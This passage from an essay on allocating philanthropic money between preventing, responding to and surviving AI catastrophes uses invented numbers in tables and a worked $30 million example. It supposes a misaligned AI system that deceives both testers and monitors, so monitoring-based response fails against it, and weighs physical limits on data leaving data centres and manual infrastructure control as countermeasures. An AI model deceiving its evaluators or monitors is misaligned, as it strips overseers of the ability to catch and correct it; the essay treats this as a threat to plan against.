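Someone who thinks a superintelligence would defeat any preparation has an obvious reason to fund only prevention. But people who reject that view can also have good reasons to favour prevention.

One is that irreversible harm isn't the only thing worth avoiding. In the example with c at 0.5, g at 0.8 and e at 0.1, halving any of the three has the same effect on irreversible harm but not on lesser disasters:

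| Change | Irreversible harm | Global catastrophe | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 per cent | 40 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Halve c | 2 per cent | 20 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Halve g | 2 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Halve e | 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 50 per cent |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote only about extinction. Halving the chance that prevention, response or resilience fails reduces that risk by the same amount, whichever of the three is improved. Most people also want to avoid a pandemic that kills millions and then ends. For them, if each halving takes the same effort, prevention is worth more than response, and response is worth more than resilience.

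One can also judge each layer by the value of the lives it saves, taking into account how often catastrophes of each size occur. Smaller catastrophes are more common, so this method can favour the earlier layers even when it gives extra value to lives saved in larger catastrophes. But it infers the effect on extinction from the share of the population that survives, so someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction would do better to estimate that probability directly. The other benefits of prevention might help that person decide between two equally good options, but they wouldn't justify spending several times as much to halve the risk of extinction.

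A commenter on Founders Pledge's *Navigating risks from advanced artificial intelligence* disputes another argument for prevention, that people will get only one try at aligning a powerful AI. The commenter argues that the first general systems are too weak to disempower humanity, so developers will have many attempts and will learn from each. If so, containing an early failure protects people and also gives developers something to study. The guide lists global resilience first among the four areas it recommends to donors. The others are government capacity, coordination between major powers and companies, and technical research.

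Prevention can receive a large share of the money and still not have enough. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five leading AI companies, and less than 1 per cent at one of them. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Some of the 41 shortlisted applications it rejected may have been poor value, but prevention still seems able to absorb more money.

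Bernardi and colleagues reply that prevention will get harder as the number of developers grows. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Prevention would have to reach more developers, including some who don't want safeguards, so halving c would take more effort. Installing a manual switch in a power station would take the same effort however many companies train models. This favours starting on the later layers now, since many of their measures take years to build.

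### A worked allocation

In the following example, all the numbers are invented. A foundation has $30 million for the misaligned-system path. In 1,000 possible futures, 200 catastrophes begin, 80 become global and 16 become irreversible, so c is 0.2, g is 0.4 and e is 0.2. The foundation can buy packages of work at $10 million each, and drills and tests suggest that they would multiply the three chances as follows:

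| Stage | What the money buys | First package | Second package | Third package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | More testing before release | c × 0.75 | c × 0.9 | c × 0.95 |
| Response | AI monitoring and a team to act on it | g × 0.5 | g × 0.7 | g × 0.85 |
| Resilience | Manual operation of infrastructure | e × 0.6 | e × 0.8 | e × 0.9 |

The best three packages are the ones with the lowest multipliers, two for response and one for resilience. Together they multiply the risk by 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21, which lowers the irreversible outcomes from 16 to about 3.4.

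Now suppose that some of the catastrophes have a shared cause, a system that deceives both the testers and the monitors. The totals are the same as before, but they divide like this:

| | Catastrophes | Global | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive system | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Other cases | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 16 |

The deceptive systems cause only a fifth of the catastrophes but three quarters of the irreversible outcomes, because the response always fails against them. If the drills used only honest systems, their results apply only to catastrophes caused by honest systems. Manual operation is assumed to work equally well against both kinds of system.

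The original plan now leaves 12 × 0.6 outcomes from deceptive systems and 4 × 0.21 from the rest, or about 8.0 in total, more than twice what the foundation expected. Moving $10 million from the second response package to the second resilience package lowers the total to 12 × 0.48 plus 4 × 0.24, or about 6.7. The best split is now one response package and two resilience packages, where before it was the reverse.

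The second plan is better if deceptive systems account for more than a fifth of the irreversible outcomes, so a rough estimate of that share may be enough for the foundation to choose between the plans.

Physical limits on how much data can leave data centres would be a still better response. They would cost $10 million, or one package, and would multiply g by 0.75 whether or not the system was lying. In the original calculation, they looked worse than either of the first two monitoring packages. Combined with two packages of manual operation, they multiply the risk by 0.36 in every case and leave about 5.8 irreversible outcomes. The split is still $10 million for response and $20 million for resilience.
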